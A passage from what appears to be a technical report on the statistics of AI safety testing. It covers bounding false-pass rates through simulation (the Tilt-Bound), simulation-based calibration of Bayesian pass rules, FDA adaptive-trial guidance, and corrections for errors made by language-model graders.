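Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, found a larger effect in a clinical trial design that tests one treatment on four groups of patients. The design's statistical model shares information between groups, so good results in one group raise the estimates for the others. The designers of the original trial had chosen settings that keep false positives rare when the treatment helps nobody. But when the treatment helps only some groups, the upper bound on the false-positive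 rate reaches 60% for some combinations. A safety test that pools attack types this way could make a similar error, because clean results on several types would lower the estimated risk of a dangerous one.

### Extending a simulated rate to its neighbours

Yang and colleagues developed a method, Continuous Simulation Extension, that covers the gaps between simulated values:

1. Choose a family of distributions for the data, described by unknown parameters θ, and a bounded range of θ to cover.
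2. Divide the unacceptable part of that range into small regions. No region may cross a line where the definition of an error changes, such as the 1% line for version B.
3. Pick one point θ₀ in each region, simulate the whole test there many times, and count the false passes.
4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the false-pass rate at θ₀, which allows for Monte Carlo error.
5. Use an inequality called the Tilt-Bound to extend this to every other point in the region.
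6. Report the highest bound over all the regions.

If step 4 uses 95% bounds, the number reported in step 6 is at or above the true worst-case rate with at least 95% probability, however many regions there are. The true worst case lies in one particular region, and the reported number can be too low only if that region's bound is too low.

To derive the Tilt-Bound, let X be all the data from one test, and let F(X) be 1 if the system passes and 0 if it doesn't. Write E_θ for an average over datasets from a system with parameters θ. Then f(θ) = E_θ[F(X)] is the probability that this system passes. The simplest version of the method requires the probability (or density) of a dataset x to have the form

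d_θ(x) = h(x) · exp[θ·T(x) − A(θ)].

Here T(x) is a summary of the data, h(x) does not involve θ, and A(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this an exponential family. For the running example, T is the number of failures k, θ is log[p/(1 − p)], and A(θ) is n·log(1 + e^θ), which equals −n·log(1 − p).

Let v be the displacement from θ₀ to another point in the region, and let L(x) be the ratio of the two probabilities, d_{θ₀+v}(x)/d_{θ₀}(x). Weighting each dataset from θ₀ by L turns an average at θ₀ into an average at the new point, so

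f(θ₀ + v) = E_θ₀[F(X)·L(X)].

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any q > 1, with r = q/(q − 1),

E_θ₀[F·L] ≤ (E_θ₀[F^r])^(1/r) · (E_θ₀[L^q])^(1/q).

Since F is always 0 or 1, F^r equals F, and the first factor is f(θ₀)^(1−1/q). For the second factor, L is exp[v·T − A(θ₀ + v) + A(θ₀)], and the average of exp[q·v·T] at θ₀ is exp[A(θ₀ + qv) − A(θ₀)]. Substituting these gives the Tilt-Bound:

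f(θ₀ + v) ≤ f(θ₀)^(1−1/q) · exp{[A(θ₀ + qv) − A(θ₀)]/q − [A(θ₀ + v) − A(θ₀)]}.

The inequality holds for every q, so the software searches for the q that gives the lowest bound. Yang and colleagues prove that the bound has only one local minimum as q varies. They also prove that, for a fixed q, the bound over a region with flat sides is highest at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region.

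The only fact about the pass rule that the derivation uses is its pass rate at θ₀. The rule can therefore be a bootstrap, a Bayesian model or a neural network. The guarantee holds even if the analysis code has a bug, provided the simulation runs the same code as the real test. The derivation also covers adaptive stopping rules. For these, the simulation draws outcomes for the longest test the rule allows (473 prompts in the two-look example) and gives the rule only the outcomes it would have reached before stopping.

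### How loose the bound is for 350 prompts

For example, an evaluator could simulate the zero-failure rule at p = 1.05% to study the region from p = 1.0% to p = 1.1%. The exact false-pass rate at that point is 2.49%, and we assume for now that the evaluator knows this.

At the lower end of the region, the bound is 2.97%, which equals the true rate. The ratio L is largest for runs without failures, and only those runs pass, so Hölder's inequality becomes exact as q goes to infinity. At the upper end, the best q is about 22. The first factor is then 2.94% and the second is 1.131, so the bound is 3.33%, compared with a true rate of 2.08%. The bound rises in both directions from θ₀ because it has to hold even for a rule that passes worse models more often.

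Wider regions need fewer simulations but loosen the bound quickly. The last column below replaces the known rate at θ₀ with the upper bound from a typical study of 10,000 datasets:

| Region | Simulated at | True rate at upper end | Bound there, rate at θ₀ known | Bound there, 10,000 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 1.05% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 1.25% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
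| 1.0% to 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.08% | 5.4% | 6.4% |

The true worst case is 3.0% in all three regions, so the rule meets the 5% level in each, but 10,000 datasets are enough to prove this only for the narrowest region. Regions can be wider far above the tolerance because false passes are so rare there.

Yang and colleagues report a closer bound for a standard test on normally distributed data. They start from a point a quarter of a standard deviation from the edge of the null hypothesis and use the Tilt-Bound to limit the error rate at the edge. The bound is 2.73%, and the true rate is 2.5%. Pinsker's inequality, an older and simpler tool, gives a bound of about 13.9%.

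### Tightening the pass mark until the bound holds

An evaluator who finds a bound above α can make the test stricter and simulate again, but Yang and colleagues also give a way to set the pass mark directly. The test must reduce the data to one number S and pass the system when S is below a mark λ. Lowering λ can then only reduce the number of passes. For each region, solving the Tilt-Bound backwards gives the highest rate at θ₀ that keeps the whole region within α:

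α′ = (α · exp{−[A(θ₀ + qv) − A(θ₀)]/q + [A(θ₀ + v) − A(θ₀)]})^(q/(q−1)),

taking the least favourable v in the region and the most favourable q. The evaluator then simulates N datasets at θ₀, sorts their values of S, and sets λ to the value in position (N + 1)α′, rounded down. A new dataset from θ₀ is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places among the simulated ones, so its chance of falling below λ is at most α′. After doing this for every region, the evaluator uses the lowest λ.

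This procedure repairs the percentile bootstrap in the running example. Let S be the bootstrap bound U. A run originally passed if U was below 1%. For the region from 1.0% to 1.1%, α′ is 3.8%, so with 10,000 datasets λ is the 381st lowest value of U. About 249 datasets have no failures and give U = 0, and the next 920 or so have one failure and give U = 3/350. The new mark λ is therefore 3/350, or 0.86%. Higher failure rates give marks at least as high if the regions are small enough. Only a run without failures now passes, and the worst-case false-pass rate falls from 13.5% to 3.0%.

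The guarantee holds on average over the random simulations that set the mark, so an unlucky set can produce a mark whose false-pass rate is slightly above α. Checking the chosen mark with new random numbers would catch a rate well above α. Using too few simulations or overly wide regions makes the mark stricter, which preserves the error guarantee but reduces the test's power to pass safe systems. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for more computing.

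Yang and colleagues calibrated a drug trial to have a false-positive rate of at most 2.5%. The trial had three treatments, one control group and several chances to stop early or drop a treatment. At the critical point, simulation uncertainty used up about 0.16 percentage points of the 2.5% allowance, and the Tilt-Bound used up only 0.06. The worst case occurred when one treatment did much worse than the control and the other two matched it, rather than in the more obvious case where all three matched the control.

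### How medicines regulators treat simulated error rates

Drug regulators have dealt with this gap for years. An adaptive trial may stop early, change its size or drop a dose after an interim look at the results, and often no formula gives its false-positive rate. A false positive can lead regulators to approve a drug that doesn't work, which corresponds to a false pass in an AI safety test.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), defines the error rate as the highest probability of a false positive across all situations in which the null hypothesis is true. Because nobody can simulate all of these situations, the guidance allows developers to rule out some using medical knowledge and others using monotonicity, and to simulate a grid of values over the rest.

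In the guidance's example, a cancer trial compares death rates after two years, and experts are confident that at least 75% of untreated patients will have died by then. Simulations at death rates of 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99% could be enough if the estimated false-positive rate is below 2.5% at each. If the trial finds that only 50% of the placebo group died, FDA requires more simulations. It suggests 100,000 simulated trials per setting, which gives a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, though 10,000 might be enough if the grid is particularly fine and every estimate is below the limit.

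International guidance is moving towards asking for more justification for any design whose error rate depends on simulation. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, treats this reliance as a source of extra uncertainty. Developers would have to justify both the range and the spacing of the simulation grid. The draft also warns that changing a trial's size after seeing the interim effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change.

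Neither document requires a proof for the values between grid points. Both rely on judgement about whether the grid is fine enough, and Yang and colleagues offer their method as an objective replacement for that judgement. They note that FDA asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies from one of its pilot programmes. AI evaluators could adopt the regulators' rule of checking the assumed range against the results once the test is finished. If the guarantee assumes ρ is at most 0.1 and the attempts are more alike than that, the guarantee no longer applies, but evaluators cannot detect this from a run with no failures.

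### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee applies only within the chosen range. Yang and colleagues calibrated their drug trial for success rates between roughly 27% and 73%. When they let one treatment's success rate fall below that range, the worst-case false-positive rate rose to about 3.1%.

The true distribution must also belong to the chosen family. The method can handle tasks whose hidden failure rates follow a beta distribution by simulating those rates as part of the data and withholding them from the test. But a guarantee for all beta distributions with p at least 1% and ρ at most 0.1 would not cover the previous section's model, which concentrates its failures on 9.2% of tasks. That model passes more often than the beta model with the same p and ρ. Adding regions or simulations within the beta family would not reveal the difference.

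Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis under several families, or using a larger family that contains them. They also argue that results from the wrong family can still be partial evidence if the test statistic roughly follows a bell curve under both that family and the correct one. Counts of rare failures don't follow a bell curve, even roughly, so this argument is of little help here.

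Larger families have more unknown parameters, and each one multiplies the number of regions to simulate. With 100 slices per parameter, two parameters make 10,000 regions and four make 100 million. The drug trial had four parameters, and a uniformly fine grid would have needed 281 trillion regions. Yang and colleagues cut this to 38.6 million by using large regions wherever errors were rare, and ran 960 billion simulated trials in five days on one graphics processor. They did not demonstrate the method with more than four parameters. An evaluator who gave each of 35 tasks its own failure rate would have 35 parameters, far too many for any grid. The beta distribution reduces them to two, but it requires an assumption about how failure rates vary between tasks.

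## Simulation-based calibration of tests built on Bayesian models

A grid over 35 separate task failure rates is too large to simulate, but a Bayesian model can handle that many unknowns. It describes each unknown with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed data given the unknowns.

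### A pass rule based on the posterior

A Bayesian safety test passes a system if the posterior probability that p is below τ is high enough, for example at least 95%. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the same kind of rule for medicines. A trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability.

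Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the prior for p is Beta(1, 99), which has density 99(1 − p)⁹⁸. This prior has a mean of 1% and gives a 63% probability that p is below 1%. An evaluator who started with a uniform prior and saw an earlier version of the model complete 98 prompts without a failure would hold this belief. After k failures in n new prompts, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 99 + n − k). With no failures in 200 prompts, the posterior probability that p is below 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or 95.05%, so the model passes. With one failure, the probability is 80.1%, so the model does not pass.

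This posterior has an exact formula, but the posterior for a model with a separate failure rate for each of 35 tasks usually does not. Evaluators therefore use software to draw random samples from it, often by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each draw is a random step from the last. If the code has a bug or the algorithm explores some values poorly, the software still returns a probability, so the evaluator needs a way to check whether that probability is right.

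### How simulation-based calibration works

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a check that needs no correct posterior for comparison. A coverage study fixes the true value, whereas simulation-based calibration (SBC) draws a new one from the prior for every dataset:

1. Draw a true failure rate p\* from the prior.
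2. Simulate the whole test at that failure rate, to get a dataset y.
3. Run the analysis software on y, to get L draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below p\*. This count is the rank of p\*, and it lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 R times, plot a histogram of the ranks, and check whether it is uniform.

The evaluator ranks any other unknowns in the model, such as the correlation ρ, in the same way. Talts and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring ranks so that each bar of the histogram contains about 20 datasets. With 1,000 datasets and 999 draws for each, this gives 50 bars of 20 ranks each. If the ranks are uniform, about 99% of the bars would then contain between 10 and 32 datasets.

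### Why the ranks are uniform

Write π(p) for the prior, π(y | p) for the probability of the data at failure rate p, and π(y) for the overall probability of the data. Steps 1 and 2 produce a pair (p\*, y) with joint density

π(p\*) · π(y | p\*) = π(y) · π(p\* | y).

The right-hand side describes the same pair in the opposite order, with the data drawn first and p\* then drawn from the posterior for those data. If the software is correct, its L draws come independently from that same posterior. For any given dataset y, p\* and the software's draws are then L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so p\* has each possible rank with probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every y, so it also holds across all the simulated datasets.

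Talts and colleagues reach the same result by calculation. Let u be the posterior probability of a value below p\*. Since p\* is itself a draw from the posterior, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the L draws falls below p\* with probability u, so

P(rank = r) = [L!/(r!(L − r)!)] · ∫₀¹ uʳ(1 − u)^(L−r) du = 1/(L + 1).

The proof requires independent draws, but successive MCMC draws are correlated. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only, for example, every tenth draw, spaced far enough apart to make the remaining correlation negligible. The proof also assumes that no two values tie. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to quantities that can tie by choosing at random among the tied ranks.

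### Reading the histogram

The shape of an uneven histogram often indicates what is wrong. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls below or above most of the draws too often, so ranks near 0 and L are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. Correlated draws also produce spikes at the two ends. If the posteriors are too wide, the true value falls near the middle of the draws too often, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws tend to be too low, the true value exceeds too many of them, and the histogram slopes upwards to the right.

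The upward slope is the most worrying pattern for a safety test, because it means the software is underestimating failure rates and will pass too many systems. A U shape is also worrying, because an overconfident posterior can reach 95% on too little evidence. A hump usually means the test is too cautious and has less power than it should.

Talts and colleagues used SBC to check INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence across Kenya. The histogram from 1,000 simulated datasets showed no clear problem, but a plot of the cumulative distribution of ranks showed slightly too many low ranks. They attribute the error to small counts, which carry little information. They consider the approximation good for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country with 0.1% prevalence, where too many counts would be zero. A safety test with a tolerance of 1% or less is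 closer to the 0.1% case, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a good SBC result that someone else obtained where failures were more common.

SBC can also help repair a posterior. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, widen the computed intervals until they contain the true value as often as they should across the simulated datasets. In a standard example with data from eight schools, they had to make the intervals from a fast approximation about 2.5 times as wide. The repaired intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but not necessarily at any particular failure rate.

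### Errors that cancel

Because SBC combines the ranks from all the simulated datasets, errors in opposite directions can cancel. The extreme case is software that ignores the data and returns the prior as its posterior. The true value and the L draws then all come from the prior, so the ranks are uniform.

The Beta(1, 99) example with 200 prompts shows the cancellation. About 33% of simulated tests have no failures, and in 75% of those the true failure rate is lower than a random draw from the prior. The same is true in only 38% of the other tests. Draws from a correct posterior would give 50% in both groups, but draws from the prior give 50% only when the groups are combined.

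SBC can detect software that returns the prior instead of the posterior, provided it ranks a quantity that depends on the data, as Modrák and colleagues showed. Such software passes if SBC ranks only quantities that depend on the parameters alone, such as p. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, a later text from 2026, is therefore too pessimistic in warning that a model returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test. The most useful data-dependent quantity is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at a given parameter value, which for k failures in n prompts is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The data tend to be more probable at the true failure rate than at a random draw from the prior. If the software returns the prior, the likelihood at the true value therefore ranks too high whether or not the test had failures,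 so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown averages and three observations. When the software returned the prior, ranking the likelihood exposed the error after a handful of simulated datasets. When the software ignored one of the three observations, exposing the error took about 20 datasets. But with 20 observations and one ignored, the likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 datasets. Ranking only the likelihood of the ignored observation revealed the error much sooner, but an evaluator would have to suspect that observation first. Software that skips one prompt in 200 would be even harder to catch, although a single failure decides the verdict in the example above.

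In theory, any error in the computed posterior shows up in the ranks of some data-dependent quantity. Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one has uniform ranks only if the two densities agree almost everywhere. Because an evaluator can't compute this ratio without already having the correct posterior, Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking each parameter, the likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the decision. Ranking many more would produce false alarms by chance.

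The likelihood can be slow to reveal a bug. In a case adapted from a user forum, an exponent in a formula was too small by one. One of the parameters and the prior density each revealed the mistake quickly, but the likelihood took much longer. Ranking parameters one at a time also misses errors in how they vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies SBC to a model of how language models make decisions, treats uniform ranks over 999 datasets as strong evidence against many kinds of software error, but acknowledges this gap. In a safety test, the posteriors for p and ρ could each look right even if the software computed the relationship between them incorrectly.

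### Checking the region that the data point to

A prior often covers many values that the data later rule out. Software may work well across most of this range and badly near the values that matter, or the reverse. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws each simulation's true value from the posterior given the real data. It then simulates a new dataset using that value and computes a second posterior from the real and simulated data together. If the software is correct, the rank of the true value among draws from the second posterior is uniform. The proof is the same as before, with the first posterior as the prior.

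The second posterior has to use both the original and the simulated data. Cai and colleagues show that if it uses only the simulated data and the original prior, the ranks are uneven even when the computation is exact. In the running Bayesian example, a run of 200 prompts with no failures gives a posterior mean failure rate of 0.33%. When new datasets are simulated from that posterior and analysed alone, the estimates average 0.56%, because the original prior pulls them up towards 1%. Analysing the original and simulated data together brings the average back to 0.33%.

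Säilynoja and colleagues tried posterior SBC on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, a structure similar to repeated attempts at a set of tasks. They wrote the model in two mathematically equivalent ways. Ordinary SBC with 500 datasets showed no problem with either version. Posterior SBC showed that one was unreliable for a dataset in which the groups differed widely, and the other for a dataset in which they barely differed. In the second case, the unreliable version often overestimated the differences between groups. A safety test with few failures also provides little information about how tasks differ, so it could well have a similar problem.

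In this example, the software's own diagnostics also gave warnings. Neural networks trained to produce posteriors directly have no comparable diagnostics, but posterior SBC is quick to run on them because they produce each new posterior in very little time. For one such model of human decision-making, ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results, but posterior SBC showed that one parameter was badly miscalibrated on both real datasets.

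Ordinary SBC can also indicate a problem that disappears near the real data, as it did in a model of predator and prey populations. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 datasets, whereas posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500, because the software was slow on the implausible datasets that the prior produced. Säilynoja and colleagues describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a posterior.

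Posterior SBC is less useful for studying false passes, because only unacceptable systems can produce them and it simulates few such systems after a pass. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, 37% of the simulated systems are unacceptable. After 200 prompts without a failure, only 5% of the systems drawn from the posterior are unacceptable.

### An exact posterior with a 13.4% false-pass rate

The Beta(1, 99) test has no computational error for SBC to detect. Its posterior comes from an exact formula, so the ranks are uniform for every quantity. Yet a model with p = 1% has a 13.4% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing 200 prompts without a failure and therefore passing. If someone described this as a test with a 5% false-pass rate, the true worst-case rate would be nearly three times that.

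The extra false passes come from the prior. With n prompts, this Bayesian test allows as many failures as the exact test would allow with n + 99. With 200 real prompts, it applies the exact test's failure limit for 299, as if the model had already completed 99 others without a failure. A model with p = 1% can fail only on the 200 real prompts, so it passes more often than it would if it had to complete all 299.

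The effect of the prior fades slowly and unevenly as the test grows. With 350 prompts, the Bayesian test passes only models with no failures, so its worst-case false-pass rate is 3.0%. With 374 prompts, it allows one failure, and the rate is 11.1%. With 1,000 prompts, it allows five failures, and the rate is 6.6%.

The table below applies the 95% rule with five different priors, each with the smallest test that a model can pass:

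| Prior | Average failure rate | Clean prompts needed | Worst-case false-pass rate | Average false-pass rate over unacceptable systems | Share of passed systems that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 298 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 50) | 2.0% | 249 | 8.2% | 1.4% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 200 | 13.4% | 4.4% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 100 | 36.6% | 24.4% | 4.95% |
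| Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.95% |

(The last two columns assume that the systems really do come from the prior in that row.)

All five tests satisfy SBC. The test in the bottom row passes every system without running any prompts, because its prior alone gives a 95.05% probability that p is below 1%.

For the Beta(1, 99) prior, the average in the fifth column is far below the worst case because most unacceptable systems drawn from this prior have failure rates well above the tolerance. The unacceptable systems fail on 2% of prompts on average, and a system with p = 2% passes only 1.8% of the time. Averaging over the prior therefore hides how often systems just above the tolerance pass, as averaging over several fixed failure rates did in the coverage studies.

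SBC also assumes the model of the data is right, because it uses the same model to simulate and to analyse. Talts and colleagues stress that the check covers only the computation. If many of the 200 prompts were near-copies of one another, SBC would not detect the duplication, because its simulator generates independent prompts.

### When an average over the prior is enough

A Bayesian statistician can reply that the worst case is the wrong quantity to control. The person deciding on a release already knows that the system passed, and needs the probability that it is unacceptable given that result. In the example, this is 4.95% if the prior is right. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) argues this for clinical trials, where the type I error rate corresponds to the false-pass rate. FDA's draft notes that a false positive in a Bayesian analysis is conditional on a positive conclusion,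 not on the treatment being ineffective.

The two approaches differ most when an evaluator checks the data more than once. Suppose the evaluator checks after 200 prompts and, if the model has not passed, checks again after 374. A model with p = 1% now passes 18.1% of the time instead of 13.4%, but the posterior probability that a passed model is unacceptable stays just under 5% at either check. The extra check is therefore harmless by the Bayesian criterion, though an evaluator who has promised a 5% false-pass rate has to account for it. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) studies trials that stop when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95%, and finds that their type I error rate depends on both the prior and the number of analyses. Only a single analysis with a weakly informative prior met the paper's targets of 5% error and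 80% power.

The Bayesian reply holds only if the prior describes the systems that evaluators actually test. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 900 had p = 1% and the rest had p = 0.05%. If they all took the 200-prompt test, 57% of those that passed would be unacceptable, but the software would still report a 95.05% probability of safety for each one.

Statisticians distinguish the analysis prior, which the test uses to compute the posterior, from the design prior, which generates the true values in a simulation. Ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses the same prior for both, so it can't show what happens when they differ. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) describes a proposal to average the type I error rate over a design prior. The FDA recommends trying a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic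 ones.

FDA's draft allows either approach, depending on the purpose of the prior. If the prior expresses a lack of information, or if the Bayesian model mainly serves to manage a complicated adaptive trial, developers can set the required probability c to keep the type I error rate within its limit. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, they can base the decision on the posterior probability itself. FDA asks for strong justification in that case and warns that if a children's trial gave full weight to earlier results from adults, the adult results alone could meet the success criterion before any child took part. Developers can address this by discounting the earlier evidence. If each of the 98 clean prompts from the earlier model version counts as half a prompt, the prior becomes Beta(1, 50), and the new version needs 249 clean prompts instead of 200.

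For AI systems, averaging the error rate over the prior is most defensible when evaluators have measured the failure rates of many similar systems. A company that screens hundreds of small variants of one model and later learns how often each failed can build a prior from those records and keep checking it. The worst-case rate is the better choice when a developer selects both the prior and the system to test, or when a new model may behave differently from its predecessors. Of the two, only the worst-case rate can support a published statement that unacceptable systems pass at most 5% of the time.

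A somewhat larger test often makes the choice unnecessary. With 299 prompts, the Beta(1, 99) prior and the same 95% rule allow no failures, so the worst-case false-pass rate is 4.95%. If the prior is right, the probability that a system that passes is unacceptable falls to 1.8%.

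## Grading errors, repeated attempts and tuned thresholds

The exact, bootstrap and Bayesian tests described so far take a list of correctly graded outcomes and produce a single verdict. In a real evaluation, a person or a language model has to grade each response, the developer may return with a new version after a failed test, and the team may have chosen the system's settings by looking at test results. The false-pass rate depends on all of these steps, so an evaluator who checks only the formula can confirm a rate of 3.0% for a procedure that passes unacceptable models several times as often.

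### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose a language model grades the 350 responses in the running example and misses 20% of the failures. A tested model with p = 1% then has a recorded failure rate of 0.8%, so its chance of passing with no recorded failures is 0.992³⁵⁰, or 6.0%, instead of 3.0%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the false-pass rate is 17.3%, about the same as when half of the failures left no score.

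False alarms have the opposite effect. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a model with p = 0.05% passes only 2.5% of the time, down from 84%. These errors are easy to remove because a person can recheck the few flagged responses. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* gives similar advice for medical surveys, where a second, independent test of everyone who tests positive eliminates almost all false positives. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of responses that the grader marked as safe.

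### Correcting for the grader's errors

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that uses two sets of responses. People and the grader both label a small calibration set, and the grader alone labels a much larger set of n responses. The calibration set gives estimates of the grader's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe responses it flags.

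A model that fails at exactly the tolerance gets flagged at the rate

τ′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · τ.

Testing whether p is below τ is therefore equivalent to testing whether the flagged share is below τ′, provided the grader flags failures more often than safe responses. The evaluator knows τ′ only approximately, so the pass mark includes a margin for the estimation error:

c = τ′ − z · √[τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − τ)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

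Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and safe responses in the calibration set, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. The evaluator puts the estimated TPR and FPR into the formula, and the model passes if the flagged share of the large set is below c.

Suppose the tolerance is 25% and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the sizes Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. If the calibration set contains 25 failures, of which the grader flags 20, and 75 safe responses, of which it flags 15, then τ′ is 35% and the pass mark c is 28.4%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 14.0%. A test on the 100 human labels alone, using the same bell-curve approximation, has a pass mark of 17.9%, so good models find it harder to pass with this grader than with the human labels alone. If the grader had flagged 24 of the 25 failures and only three of the safe responses, the pass mark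 would correspond to a true failure rate of 21.4%, and using the grader would be worthwhile.

Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the grader helps, which is hard to meet when failures are rare. If the tolerance is 1%, the model fails 0.5% of the time and the grader catches 90% of failures, their large-sample formula implies that the grader improves on the human labels when it flags 0.1% of safe responses, but not when it flags 1%.

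According to the abstract, the false-pass rate stays within the nominal level in finite samples, but the theorem is weaker. It bounds the rate by α plus error terms of order 1/√n, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀, with unspecified constants. The proof approximates the binomial counts with a normal distribution, so the guarantee is asymptotic, like those of the bootstrap. The method kept to its 5% level in simulations and on three datasets of toxic or unsafe text, but the simulations used a tolerance of 25%, where failures are plentiful.

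The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, although the theorem's wording suggests that it holds for each one. In an example from the paper's appendix, a hate-speech classifier was wrong on 41% of posts, well above the tolerance of 30%. In one calibration set of 25 posts, the grader appeared to flag 52.9% of the correct classifications, which raised τ′ to 67.0% and the pass mark to about 46%. The grader flagged 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. Three other calibration sets shown for the same grader gave an FPR between 0% and 15.8%. When a calibration set is misleading in this way, labelling more responses by machine makes the wrong verdict more certain.

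### A calibration set with no grading errors

If the grader makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the estimated TPR is 1 and the estimated FPR is 0. Both calibration terms in the margin are then zero, and τ′ equals τ. The formula treats the grader as perfect, with no uncertainty about its error rates, just as the bootstrap gives zero uncertainty after a run with no failures.

The appendix of *Noisy but Valid* uses a set of 25 posts that contains only three classification errors. The grader caught all three, which gives an exact 95% lower bound of 37% on its true positive rate. The verdict was still correct because the flagged share was far above the tolerance.

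The verdict can easily be wrong when failures are rare. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the model fails on exactly 1% of prompts, and the grader misses 20% of failures but never raises a false alarm. With 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the calibration set turns out as follows:

| Calibration set of 100 | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 37% | The TPR is undefined |
| At least one failure, all caught | 45% | The model passes 66% of the time |
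| At least one failure missed | 18% | The model almost never passes |

Even if the evaluator does not grant a pass when the TPR is undefined, the false-pass rate is about 30%. With 350 machine labels, an error-free calibration set would lead to a false pass 6.0% of the time. Adding machine labels raises that rate to 66% because the flagged share settles at 0.8%, just below the pass mark of 0.84%.

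Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve may be inaccurate for rare failures or for calibration sets of fewer than five, and they suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds in those cases. But the accuracy depends on the number of failures in the calibration set rather than its size, and a set of 100 can easily contain none.

An exact version takes two steps. The evaluator first computes a lower bound on the TPR with 97.5% confidence, then multiplies it by τ and runs the exact test against the product at the 2.5% level. This works because a model that fails at rate p is flagged at a rate of at least TPR · p, whatever the FPR. The chances of error in the two steps add up to at most 5%. If the grader catches 50 known failures out of 50, the lower bound is 92.9%, and the model must go 396 prompts without a flag instead of 299.

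The 50 failures are hard to get. Finding them by random sampling from a model with p = 1% would take about 5,000 human labels, and an evaluator with as few as 299 human labels could run the exact test without a grader. The grader is useful when the tolerance is much stricter. At 0.01%, the exact test needs 29,956 human-graded prompts, whereas a test with the grader would need about 39,700 prompts but no human labels beyond the 50. The known failures would then have to come from earlier models or from examples written by people, and the evaluator would have to assume that the grader catches the new model's failures as often as it catches these.

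Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for longer. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) cites false-positive rates of 0.1% to 1.1% for five COVID-19 antibody tests, when few people had antibodies. It found that coverage was erratic for standard corrected intervals and better for some intervals that include every value an appropriate hypothesis test would not reject. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) notes that the interval's width never shrinks to zero as the survey grows, because the test's accuracy remains uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to language-model graders, with intervals that reflect the uncertainty from both sets of labels.

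These corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes, the calibration set measures only how well the grader agrees with them. An evaluator who knows the human error rates can correct for this, but only if people and the grader make mistakes independently. If both missed the same subtle failures, their mistakes would not be independent, and the estimated TPR would be too high.

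### High agreement can make the problem worse

Researchers often justify a grader by reporting how closely it agrees with people, then analyse its scores as if people had assigned them. Arawjo simulated this practice for tests that compare two or more systems. In these tests, a false positive is a reported difference between equally good systems. The false-positive rate is therefore not a false-pass rate, but the cause is the same. On scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally describe as almost perfect. The rate returned to the nominal 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

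A likely reason is that erratic scoring masks a grader's bias, such as a slight preference for long answers. When the grader scores more consistently, its agreement with people rises, but the small bias now looks like a real difference between the systems. For pass/fail grades, Arawjo found that higher agreement did reduce the risk of a false positive, but about 37% of comparisons still produced one at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

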